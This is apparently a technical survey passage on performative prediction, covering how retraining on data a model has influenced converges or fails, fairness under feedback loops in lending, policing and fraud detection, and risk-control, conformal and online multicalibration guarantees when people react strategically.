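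Whether different stakes are unfair depends partly on how they are measured. A fixed fine hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so a fine that rises with income may equalize the stakes as people experience them, even though the amounts differ. Penn and Patty cite such fines and means-tested benefits as existing cases where the same decision has different consequences for different people. This defense of unequal stakes is weaker in the third row of the table, where the favorable decision is worth twice as much to B by B's own reckoning, so the defense would have to rest on B's higher costs. Penn and Patty don't decide whether those costs justify the difference, but they note that US discrimination law recognizes concerns about both unequal treatment and unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a formally neutral rule needs justification when its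 effects are unequal.

The method also applies only to behavior that people choose in anticipation of the decision. It can't equalize disease rates or change criminal records.

When the stakes are unequal, I would not say the old guarantee fully survives, because the result equalizes the statistics by making the decisions unequal.

However, a lender that has promised only equal opportunity doesn't need the second stage. It can maintain its guarantee when base rates change and keep the stakes the same for everyone, but it has to make some decisions at random in the group with better data. It must set different stakes only if it also promises equal precision and one group's costs are higher throughout.

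## Retraining on data the model has influenced

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, companies commonly retrain it on newer data. But people respond to the retrained model too, so the data are soon out of date again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out under what conditions this cycle settles, and how good the final model is.

### Stable and optimal models

They judge a model by its performative risk:

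PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

Here z is one person's features and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is, for example by squared error. θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the population. The performatively optimal model has the lowest PR.

Retraining solves an easier problem, known as repeated risk minimization:

θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of E over z ~ D(θ_t) of ℓ(z; θ)

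When the lender retrains, it chooses the model that works best for the population its last model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

In the lending example from the first section, the repayment rate is 0.7 + 0.1θ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The first fit gives θ = 0.2, and retraining moves θ to 0.22, then 0.222, approaching the stable model at θ = 2/9. The stable model predicts that 72.2 percent will repay, and 72.2 percent do. The optimal model, at θ = 0.25, predicts 75 percent, but only 72.5 percent repay. Its squared error is still slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because its higher forecast raises the repayment rate slightly, which makes repayment easier to predict.

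A stable model can be far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a predictor can be multicalibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest performative risk of any model. A lender would struggle to notice this because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the data a model produces is enough to check that it is stable, but not that it is optimal, which requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

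### Why retraining settles when people react weakly

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three constants limit how far one change in the model can lead to another:

1. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues measure this as the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
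2. If the data move by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β, its smoothness.
3. The loss is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least γ, a property called strong convexity. If the slope changes by one unit, the bottom of the bowl moves by at most 1/γ.

Each retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one did. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the changes to about a thousandth of their original size. In the lending example the ratio is a tenth.

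If the loss isn't bowl-shaped, retraining may never settle, even when the data react only weakly to the model. Suppose the loss is yθ, which is a straight line in θ, and θ can be anything from −1 to 1. The best θ is −1 when the outcome y is positive and 1 when y is negative. If y equals εθ, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever for any positive ε, however small.

When the loss is γ-strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. So when the data react only weakly to the model (small ε), a stable model also performs nearly as well as an optimal one.

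Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on credit records of 18,357 people who could alter three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people reacted weakly to the model and diverged when they reacted strongly. The condition that guarantees settling held only at the weakest reaction strength tested, but retraining also settled at some stronger ones. A lender that fails the condition can't conclude that its retraining will diverge.

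*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when predictions strongly affect outcomes. Suppose people would watch a video for 6 minutes based on its quality alone, and each minute of predicted watch time adds β minutes because the platform displays the video more prominently. Each retraining replaces the prediction f with 6 + βf, so the predictions settle at 6 / (1 − β) if β is between 0 and 1. Two equally good videos with β values of 0.25 and 0.5 end up at 8 and 12 minutes. Both predictions are accurate, so an audit of prediction errors would not detect that the platform had favored the second video.

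If β is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. For example, if the penalty halves each new prediction, the predictions settle at 12 minutes. But people then watch for 24 minutes, so the stable model predicts only half the actual watch time. Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback strength from three successive models, which would let the platform correct for it.

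### Populations with a memory

The distribution map has no memory of earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next population depend on both the current model and the previous population. If ε limits both effects, retraining converges when

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

This is stricter. In their example, the model predicts one number, and the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome + prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each change in the outcome is 2ε times the one before. When ε is 0.6, the changes grow by 20 percent per round. If people had no memory, the last outcome would drop out of the formula and the changes would shrink by 40 percent per round.

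Groups may also hear about a new model at different times. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups with identical credit records. One reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest, and then the rates converged. Waiting for everyone to catch up before retraining only reduced the difference to 2.09 percent. A lender that audited its model after the rates converged would find no gap, although the slowest group had already missed out on loans.

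In an early workshop version of the study, strong reactions made the models repeat in cycles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its stability result to data that depend on the whole history of models. There, a sequence of models counts as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

### How a stable model can drive a group out

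People who get poor predictions may stop using a service, which leaves fewer people like them in the next round of training data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem for companies that don't know which groups their users belong to. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proved that retraining can end at a stable model with some groups gone entirely.

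Jin, Liu and colleagues give an example in a 2024 version. The true value is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, and the model predicts the same number for everyone. The best prediction is then A's share of the users. After each round, A's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses.

| Times retrained | A's share | Loss, A | Loss, B | Loss, all users |
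|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The average loss falls every round, so a company that tracked only this number would think the model was improving. The final model is also performatively optimal, since no model can have a loss below zero. Finding the optimum instead of a stable point would therefore not have saved group B.

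The convergence theorem doesn't cover the example, because each group's share carries over in full to the next round. An even split would also persist, but any imbalance grows by a fifth each round.

A second example keeps the groups' shares fixed at 70 and 30 percent and lets people manipulate their features. Scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Members of A can add 0.2 times the threshold to their scores, while members of B can add only 0.01 times the threshold. As the institution retrains to keep out unqualified members of A, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The final threshold classifies everyone in A correctly but only 88 percent of B. All of the errors are rejections of qualified people, so the true positive rate is about 24 percentage points lower for B than for A. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern for a single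 threshold, but here the institution arrives at it through routine updates, without choosing to be stricter with B.

### Fairness methods that can keep the loop from settling

Jin and colleagues argue that two popular fairness methods can prevent convergence when the company applies them each time it retrains.

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the least favorable mix of people within a set distance of the data. In one example, the true value is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, the model again predicts one number θ, and A's share of the users is (1 + θ)/2.

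1. The model starts at −0.2, so A makes up 40 percent of users. A's loss is (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44, and B's is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
2. Because A is worse off, the method raises A's weight to 60 percent, the most that the distance limit allows. The best prediction for that mix is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
3. The company deploys 0.2, and A's share rises to 60 percent. B's loss is now 1.44 and A's is 0.64.
4. The method gives B a weight of 60 percent, and the best prediction is −0.2 again.

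The model swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, and the groups take turns being worse off.

However, the swing depends on a shortcut, in which the company picks the worst mix for the model it has already deployed and holds that mix fixed while training the next one. If it solved the robust problem exactly, letting the worst mix change with the new model, it would choose 0 immediately. Both groups would then have a loss of 1, and the loop would stay there. Even if users never reacted and the split stayed even, the shortcut would make the company's choice alternate between about 0.38 and −0.38. The example is therefore a good reason to avoid the shortcut but weak evidence that feedback breaks robust optimization.

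Exact robust retraining still has no general guarantee. According to Jin and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues' method improves fairness but has no proof of convergence. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) obtain convergence in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but under stronger assumptions. They require that the robust loss itself be smooth and strongly convex, and that the worst-case distribution not be too sensitive to the model.

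The other method adds a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses. Suppose two groups are the same size. Everyone in A has feature 1 and outcome −1, everyone in B has feature 2 and outcome 1, and the model predicts θ times the feature. The squared losses are (1 + θ)² for A and (1 − 2θ)² for B. With penalty weight ρ, the company minimizes

2.5θ² − θ + 1 + ρ(2.25θ⁴ − 9θ³ + 9θ²)

When ρ is 0.6, the curvature at θ = 1 is −0.4, so the loss is no longer convex and the theorem doesn't apply. This happens because the groups' losses are equal at two points, with both at 1 when θ = 0 and both at 9 when θ = 2. The penalty is zero at each point and rises and then falls between them, although both groups fare far worse at θ = 2.

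Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so it doesn't show retraining failing to converge. The loss still has only one local minimum at a weight of 0.6, and a second appears at about 2. The 2024 version said that the penalty "will disrupt the stability", whereas the 2026 version says only that convergence isn't guaranteed, and cites a separate experiment in which retraining didn't converge.

### A penalty that preserves convergence

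Jin and colleagues propose penalizing the square of each group's loss instead of the differences between groups:

L(θ) + ρ × Σ over groups s of p_s × L_s(θ)²

L is the average loss, L_s is the loss of group s, and p_s is its share of the population. Squaring a nonnegative convex loss keeps it convex, which isn't true of squaring a difference. When the company trains on this formula, each person in group s gets a weight proportional to 1 + 2ρL_s, so groups with higher losses count for more. A second version squares each individual's loss and needs no group labels. A third reweights the groups according to their losses in the previous round.

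Their theorem says that retraining with any of these methods converges to a unique fair and stable point if

ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1

where β̃ replaces β and increases with ρ. Stronger fairness therefore requires a population that reacts less. Take half the squared error as the loss, with outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, ε must be below 1/2. With either squared penalty, it must be below 1/5 when ρ is 1 and 1/17 when ρ is 5. The reweighting version is less demanding, with limits of 2/5 and 2/9.

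Retraining can converge to a stable point that is unfair. Jin and colleagues prove that increasing ρ in the penalty on group losses never widens the loss gap at the stable point, if there are two groups, only their shares change, and the larger group always has the lower loss. For small ρ, the gap shrinks by an amount proportional to the product of the groups' shares, p_A × p_B. All else being equal, the reduction when one group is 2 percent of users is therefore about a thirteenth of what it would be at 50 percent, so the penalty is much weaker if a company waits until a group has almost left. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the gap, so it can't replace a certificate that the gap is at most 2 points.

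The experiments used simulated reactions. On synthetic data with two groups that started at 30 and 70 percent of users, all three methods narrowed the loss gap over 30 rounds. On credit data with groups defined by age, the group penalty and the reweighting changed a gap of about 0.047 only in the fourth decimal place. The version that squares individual losses cut the gap from roughly 0.04 to 0.03, while the overall loss rose from about 0.625 to 0.65.

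The formula explains why the group penalty had so little effect. The average loss is near 0.62 and the gap is 0.047, so the worse-off group's loss is only about 8 percent higher than the other group's. Its members therefore can't get more than about 8 percent extra weight, however large ρ is.

### When the model decides which outcomes get recorded

A feedback loop can also distort the records without changing people's behavior. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied systems that send police to the areas where past data show the most crime, then add the crimes those officers discover to the data. Suppose one district has 11 recorded crimes, another has 10, and the only patrol goes each day to the district with the higher count. The patrol finds another crime in the first district and returns there the next day. The second district's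 count stays at 10 even if the district has twice as much crime as the first.

Ensign and colleagues proved why such loops run away regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but can't remove it. Their fix corrects the data before it reaches the prediction system, so the system can learn the true rates without being changed internally.

Lenders face a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) handles such data by training against a worst case. In its lending simulation, retraining settled at all three sensitivities tested, but the worst-case loss may not be smooth enough for the usual convergence proof to apply.

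When a bank's fraud model blocks a new account, nobody finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster. Banks commonly label these cases as fraud when training the next model, using the old model's guesses as outcomes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters, and the model blocks half of them along with 5 percent of the honest applicants. The next model then trains on 595 cases labeled as fraud, made up of the 545 blocked applicants and the 50 fraudsters who got through. Of those 595 people, 495 are honest.

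*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice on more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank. The researchers retrained the model monthly and set its threshold to flag 5 percent of the applicants the bank had labeled honest. By the fourth model, the share of honest older applicants who were actually flagged had risen from 8 to 30 percent, and the gap between older and younger applicants had widened.

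They then gave each age group its own threshold, so that the groups had equal false positive rates on the validation data. Static guarantees cover this kind of adjustment, and the bank's figures would have shown no gap. The gap on the true labels still tended to widen as the errors accumulated. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the bank's figures closer to the truth, but it increased the difference between the age groups.

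## Guarantees that allow for a limited reaction

A classifier designed in advance for strategic applicants depends on an exact model of how they respond. A lender needs to know less if it assumes only that the population won't shift beyond some limit, but it then has to accept a weaker guarantee or a more cautious rule.

### What a shift of 5 percent can do

The simplest bound in the first section allowed each group's rate to change by as much as the probability of any event could. This limit is the total variation distance between the old and new populations:

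TV(P, Q) = max over events E of | P(E) − Q(E) |

If 5 percent of a group's members change their data and the rest don't, this distance is at most 0.05, and the group's approval rate changes by at most 5 percentage points. Let r be a group's old rate and r′ its new one. Then

| r′_A − r′_B | ≤ | r′_A − r_A | + | r_A − r_B | + | r_B − r′_B | ≤ TV_A + ε + TV_B

A certified gap of 2 points therefore becomes at most 12 if each group shifts by 5 percent.

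For true positive rates, the lender has to measure the shift among good borrowers. If it knows only that 5 percent of the whole group changed, all of them could be good borrowers, so it must divide that 5 percent by the share who would repay. With 80 percent good borrowers in A and 50 percent in B, the limit is 2 + 6.25 + 10 = 18.25 points.

The bound overstates the gap when gaming moves both groups' acceptance rates in the same direction. In the uniform example from earlier, with a threshold of 0.65, gaming raises A's acceptance rate from 35 to 55 percent and B's from 35 to 40 percent. The gap grows from 0 to 15 points, while the bound allows 25.

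### Bounds for particular kinds of shift

Chen, Raab, Wang and Liu derive tighter limits in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* by assuming more about what changes. Under label shift, the share of people who would repay changes, but the mix of features among those who would repay stays the same, as does the mix among those who would not. Error rates then stay the same, so equal opportunity and equalized odds still hold.

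Acceptance rates do change, by the change in the base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the first section's example, that difference is 60 points in A and 70 in B. If each base rate changes by up to 5 points, the acceptance gap grows by at most 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 points instead of 10. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates, so the same change in base rates can move it further from demographic parity.

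Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features repay as often as before. Let ω(x) be the frequency of features x in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. A group with acceptance rate β can then see that rate change by at most

√( β(1 − β) × Var(ω) )

The same argument works for true positive rates if we look only at good borrowers. In the earlier shift toward gig work, gig workers went from a fifth of group B's good borrowers to half, so ω is 2.5 for them and 0.625 for salaried workers. With β at 0.9, the formula limits the change to 22.5 points, compared with 30 under total variation. The true positive rate actually fell by 7.5 points. The formula helps most when a rule accepts nearly everyone or nearly nobody, and at an acceptance rate of 50 percent it is never tighter than total variation.

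Chen and colleagues also apply the formula to strategic applicants, but the printed result leaves out the square root. In their model, with a threshold of 0.5 and a manipulation budget of 0.2, a group's acceptance rate rises by 10 points. That is more than the 3.3 points the printed result allows, but within the 18 points allowed when the square root is included.

They tested the bounds on US census data, using classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The label shift bound overestimated how much the acceptance gap between men and women changed from 2014 to 2018, but it had the right order of magnitude. For classifiers moved from one state to another, the covariate shift bound on this gap was useful only at some thresholds.

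### Relaxing a rule in small steps

Under these bounds, the lender must allow for the whole shift at once. If it changes its rule gradually and collects new data after each change, it has to allow only for the reaction to the latest change. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a guarantee this way.

In their credit example, λ sets how cautious the lender is. The lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 1 − λ and sends everyone else to human review. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then default. The lender wants to keep this share at or below a target α.

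1. Start at a λ known to be safe. At λ = 1, the lender automatically approves almost nobody, so the loss is practically zero.
2. Deploy this threshold and collect data from the population that it produces.
3. On these data, find the lowest λ that satisfies the condition below.
4. Deploy the new λ and repeat until the steps become very small.

empirical loss + confidence width + τ × step ≤ α

The empirical loss is the loss the new threshold would have produced on the data just collected. The confidence width allows for an unlucky sample, and the guard term, τ × step, allows for people's reaction to the new threshold.

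Suppose α is 0.10, the width is 0.02 and τ is 0.5. To lower λ by 0.05, the lender needs a guard of 0.025, so the empirical loss must be at most 0.055. Unless the sample is unlucky, the new threshold's true loss on the old population is then at most 0.075. Let γ be the sensitivity, here the most that people's reaction can change the loss per unit change in λ. After deployment, the loss is at most 0.075 + 0.05γ. The loss therefore meets the target of 0.10 if γ is at most 0.5, but it could reach 0.115 if γ is 0.8.

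Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 in one step would require a guard of 0.25, which is more than the whole target. Ten steps of 0.05 would each require a guard of only 0.025. The guards don't accumulate across steps, because each new round of data already includes the reaction to earlier steps.

### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the lender deploys meets the target in the population that threshold produces. The final threshold's loss is also at least α − Δα, where the lender chooses Δα, so the rule isn't needlessly strict.

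The main condition is that τ be at least as large as γ, but the lender usually doesn't know γ. The loss must also change continuously with λ and never rise as λ rises. Finally, the distribution map must have no memory. If applicants take a year to learn about a new threshold, data collected after a month will understate their reaction.

The procedure stops when a step is no larger than (Δα − 2 × width) / 2τ. In the example, with a Δα of 0.05, this limit is 0.01, so the lender might need 100 rounds, each with new data on who defaulted. The lender also needs outcomes for people it didn't automatically approve. At the start, that is nearly everyone, but the lender will learn outcomes only for those the human reviewers approve.

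The theorem limits a loss, not the gap between groups, which can both rise and fall as λ rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that a static method of this kind can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss isn't monotone. A lender could instead run the procedure separately for each group, with the same α. Both losses would end up between α − Δα and α, so they would differ by at most Δα. This requires separate thresholds, and neither group may react to the other's threshold. To reduce the difference to 2 points, the lender would need a confidence width below 1 point, which takes roughly 10,000 people from each group in every round.

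Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit data with simulated gaming. Applicants who could get under the cutoff by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. The target loss was 0.30, and each round used 2,000 cases. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the final loss stayed within the target when τ was at least that large. It also stayed within the target when τ was 0.5, so a lender that followed the theorem would have been more cautious than necessary. But the target was lax. About 43 percent of these applicants would default, so the lender could automatically approve about 70 percent of the defaulters and still meet it.

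A lender that cares most about rare, large losses can use a second version of the theorem. Controlling the average of the worst 10 percent of losses requires τ to be at least ten times γ.

### Prediction sets that allow for gaming

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. For a loan applicant, the set might contain "repay", "default" or both.

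In the standard method, the lender takes, say, 99 past cases that it didn't use for training. It scores each case by how poorly the model's prediction fits what happened, and uses the 90th lowest score as a cutoff. For a new applicant, it forms a set of every outcome that would score at or below the cutoff. The score of the applicant's true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains that outcome with 90 percent probability.

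That argument fails if new applicants game the model and past ones didn't. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) have the lender list the changes applicants might make, from none to the most thorough it considers plausible. For each past case, the lender calculates the score under every listed change and keeps the worst. A cutoff based on these worst scores preserves 90 percent coverage whichever listed change people make, as long as the change doesn't affect the true outcome. With a separate cutoff for each group, every group has at least 90 percent coverage, so coverage can differ between groups by at most 10 points. *Conformal Policy Control* extends conformal methods to agents whose own actions affect the data.

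In tests with simulated gaming, standard sets contained the true outcome only 15 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the data and the model. The strategic sets did so 87 to 92 percent of the time, but they were larger. On a spam dataset with two possible outcomes, they contained 1.06 more outcomes on average than the standard sets, so most presumably contained both and were useless. Repeatedly retraining the model on gamed data beforehand reduced the difference to 0.38.

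The guarantee held when the simulated population put less effort into gaming than the lender had planned for. More effort than planned could break it, unless the lender had planned for so much that further effort made little difference.

Csillag and colleagues prove that coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between people's real changes and the closest change on the list. But this bound can be useless even when the lender is nearly right. If the lender expects everyone to add exactly 0.20 to their score and they all add 0.19, the distance is 1, the largest possible. Csillag and colleagues recommend making the assumed changes partly random, but this tightens the bound only if people's real changes are random too.

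### Where the limit comes from

Li and colleagues could calculate the sensitivity because they had programmed the reaction themselves. They suggest that a real lender use its knowledge of the field to choose a large enough τ.

Sometimes the way decisions affect people limits how much the population can shift. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers loans that change borrowers' chances of repaying. Moving the approval threshold affects only people whose decision flips, so the sensitivity is the effect of a loan times the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, and at most 3 percent of applicants fall within any hundredth of the score range (a density of 3), the sensitivity is at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Moving the threshold by 0.05 then shifts the population by at most 0.3 ×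 0.05, or 1.5 percent.

Gaming can be much more abrupt. In the uniform example, a threshold of 0.80 leads 20 percent of group A to raise their scores to exactly 0.80. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.79, they will stop at 0.79. The total variation distance is at least 20 percent however small the step, so no finite sensitivity can describe the reaction. The condition in Li and colleagues' theorem also fails, because it must hold for every rule the lender might evaluate, including a threshold of 0.795. Their procedure might still work here, since the lower threshold lets in only another 1 percent of group A.

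Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that no method can guarantee useful prediction sets at a stable model if the lender knows only that the sensitivity is at most some number L, and L is 1 or more. When L is below 1, the data needed grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − L)², which is 4 times the usual amount at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9. But L depends on units. Measuring the lender's threshold on a scale from 300 to 850 instead of 0 to 1 makes L 550 times smaller without any change in behavior. Comparing L with 1 makes sense in their proof because the predictions and outcomes share a scale.

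They advise lenders to estimate sensitivity from pilot deployments. Suppose a lender tries two thresholds 0.05 apart in similar cities, then evaluates one rule on the data from both. If the losses differ by 0.01, the estimated sensitivity is 0.2. But with a confidence width of 0.02 on each loss, the true difference could be 0.05 and the sensitivity 1. Estimating the sensitivity to within 0.1 would take 64 times as much data. Sensitivity is the largest such ratio for any pair of thresholds, so a pilot can show that a τ is too small but not that it is large enough.

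In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Csillag and colleagues and Mahrous and Di Pietro, programs generated people's reactions, so the results don't show how large sensitivity is in practice. A lender can also estimate the distribution map itself from samples, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this introduces an estimation error. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn about people's reactions from data:

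- *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) estimates a response rate from a sample of the population and illustrates its bounds with data from the German employment service.
- *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) compares nearby deployments, without assuming why people react.
- *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) uses data on how individuals responded to earlier models.

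*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) instead treats any assumed map as wrong and looks for a model that performs well despite the error. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) points out that sensitivity grows when features become easier to manipulate, so an estimate that was once right can also go out of date.

Applicants who coordinate could exceed any limit based on their past behavior. Suppose a trick spreads online once the threshold is low enough to make it worthwhile, and an extra 10 percent of applicants get automatic approval and then default. In the worked step above, the loss could reach 0.055 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.175, although the guard allowed only 0.025 for people's reaction. The next round of data would reveal the problem, but Li and colleagues' procedure never raises λ again. It would stop and return the unsafe threshold, so the lender would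 need its own rule for returning to a safer one.

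## Guarantees that hold whatever the reaction

A lender doesn't need to assume any limit on people's reactions if it makes forecasts one at a time and keeps correcting them as outcomes arrive. Foster and Vohra laid the basis for this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by proving that a forecaster can become calibrated even if an adversary chooses every outcome. Their result involves no distribution D, so it doesn't assume that future applicants resemble past ones. However, it guarantees only calibration, which doesn't make error rates equal.

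### A game against an adversary

The theory treats forecasting as a game with many rounds:

1. The adversary knows the forecaster's algorithm and has seen all earlier forecasts and outcomes. It picks an applicant and that applicant's chance of repaying.
2. The forecaster sees the applicant's features and makes a forecast.
3. The applicant repays or defaults.

A guarantee that holds against every adversary also holds under gaming, a recession or a trick that spreads online, because the adversary could choose any of these.

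The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise the adversary could calculate each forecast in advance and have the applicant repay only if the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 would then be at least 0.5 too low, and every other forecast at least 0.5 too high.

*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of guarantee to multicalibration, with an efficient algorithm for large collections of overlapping groups. The algorithm sorts forecasts into n buckets, such as 0.6 to 0.7. For each group and bucket, it keeps a tally V of outcomes minus forecasts, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. A tally of +200 means 200 more people repaid than the forecasts implied.

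The algorithm tries to keep all the tallies small by controlling a single number, known as a potential function:

L = sum over groups and buckets of [ exp(ηV) + exp(−ηV) ]

The constant η sets how strongly L responds to large tallies. The largest tallies dominate L, so no tally can be large when L is small.

If the forecaster knew the chance of repayment that the adversary had picked, it could forecast that number, and no tally would change on average. The forecaster doesn't know it, but by the minimax theorem from game theory, a player who can randomize does as well in a game like this by moving first as by moving second. So some random choice of forecast must limit the expected growth of L just as well, whatever the adversary does.

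### How the algorithm picks a forecast

Gupta and colleagues found a simple way to calculate this random choice. For each bucket, the algorithm adds up exp(ηV) − exp(−ηV) over the groups the applicant belongs to. The sum is positive if forecasts in that bucket have mostly been too low for those groups and negative if they have mostly been too high.

Suppose η is 0.006 and the applicant belongs to one group. The group's tally is +200 for forecasts from 0.6 to 0.7 and −80 for forecasts from 0.7 to 0.8, so the sums are about +3 and −1. The algorithm then forecasts just below 0.7 with probability 1/4 and exactly 0.7 with probability 3/4.

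If the applicant repays, the forecast was 0.3 too low. This makes matters worse in the lower bucket and better in the upper one, and the two effects on L cancel on average:

1/4 × 3 × 0.3 − 3/4 × 1 × 0.3 = 0

If the applicant defaults, the error is −0.7 instead of 0.3, and the effects still cancel. The adversary can't prevent this because it has to act before the random draw. When the sums are positive in every bucket, the algorithm forecasts 1, since no outcome can then increase a tally. When they are all negative, it forecasts 0.

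The remaining second-order effect is small, multiplying L by at most about 1 + 2η² per round. With 100 groups, 10 buckets and 100,000 rounds, L starts at 2,000 and its expected value stays below about 4 million. Taking the logarithm and dividing by η shows that the largest tally is at most about 2,500 on average. With 10,000 groups it would be about 3,100, so adding groups reduces accuracy only slightly.

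But the bound is the same for large and small groups. If 20,000 members of a group received forecasts in one bucket, a tally of 2,500 means the forecasts were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. If only 2,000 members did, the bound guarantees nothing, because even the worst possible forecasts couldn't produce a tally above 2,000.

The argument extends beyond calibration. In *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022) consider a learner with d kinds of loss, each between −C and C in every round. They prove that after T rounds, the largest of its d total losses is at most 4C√(T ln d) above what it could have guaranteed if the adversary had moved first in every round. For calibration, that guaranteed loss is close to zero, because a forecaster that moved second could forecast the true chance.

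### How many rounds it takes

Gupta and colleagues limit the largest single tally. Much of the later work uses a stricter measure, which adds up the sizes of each group's tallies across all forecast values and takes the largest total for any group. This total can be much larger than any single tally, so rates for the two measures aren't comparable.

In the worst case, this total error grows like T^(2/3). To see why, suppose a forecaster knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding can add as much as T/m to the total error. If the forecaster uses each value T/m times, chance adds an error of about √(T/m) for each, or √(mT) in total. With a million rounds and 100 values, rounding and chance each contribute about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Using more values would increase the error from chance, while using fewer would increase the rounding error.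 So an average error of 0.01 takes about a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the same total error would average 0.1 per member.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. In its simplest construction, each applicant's features reveal their true chance of repaying. Three groups are defined by both the applicant and the forecast: people whose forecasts are well above their true chance, well below it, or close to it. A forecaster that strays from the true chances accumulates bias in one of the first two groups, while one that reports them accumulates noise in the third.

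A lender that cares about a few fixed groups, defined only by applicants' features, may do better by running a separate forecaster for each combination of memberships, such as eight forecasters for three groups. Its error then grows at the same rate as calibration error without groups. The best possible rate is unknown but lies between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3). This approach doesn't help with many groups, because each extra group can double the number of forecasters. If the number of groups grows with the cube of log T, the worst-case error is again about T^(2/3), even if the groups depend only on features.

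People's reactions may be much milder than the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a single algorithm that does better on easier sequences without needing to know in advance that they are easy. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Outcomes | Total error grows like | Average error after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
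| Worst case, with groups | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Chance of repayment changes three times, no groups | √(4T) | 0.002 |
| Chance of repayment never changes, no groups | √T | 0.001 |

The algorithm starts with a single bucket from 0 to 1 and splits a bucket in half once it has collected enough forecasts. A bucket half as wide needs four times as many forecasts before it splits, because splitting is worthwhile only once rounding causes more error than noise does. If the chance of repayment hardly changes, most forecasts fall into a few buckets and the others never split.

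Predicting more than two outcomes is far harder. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), by Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, studies forecasts for n outcomes, for which the worst-case total error over T rounds grows like T^(n/(n+1)). At that rate, a lender that distinguished between repayment, late payment and default would need about 100 million rounds to reach an average error of 0.01, and one that distinguished between ten outcomes would need 10²². If the true probabilities always lay along a single line, for example because every applicant was a mixture of two fixed types, the paper's algorithm would need only about 10 million rounds for ten outcomes.

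### Forecasts that people can see

In Huang and colleagues' model, the adversary can react to the probabilities of the possible forecasts but not to the forecast the algorithm draws. A borrower whose interest rate depends on the drawn forecast doesn't fit this model and could behave like the adversary who defeats every forecaster that doesn't randomize.

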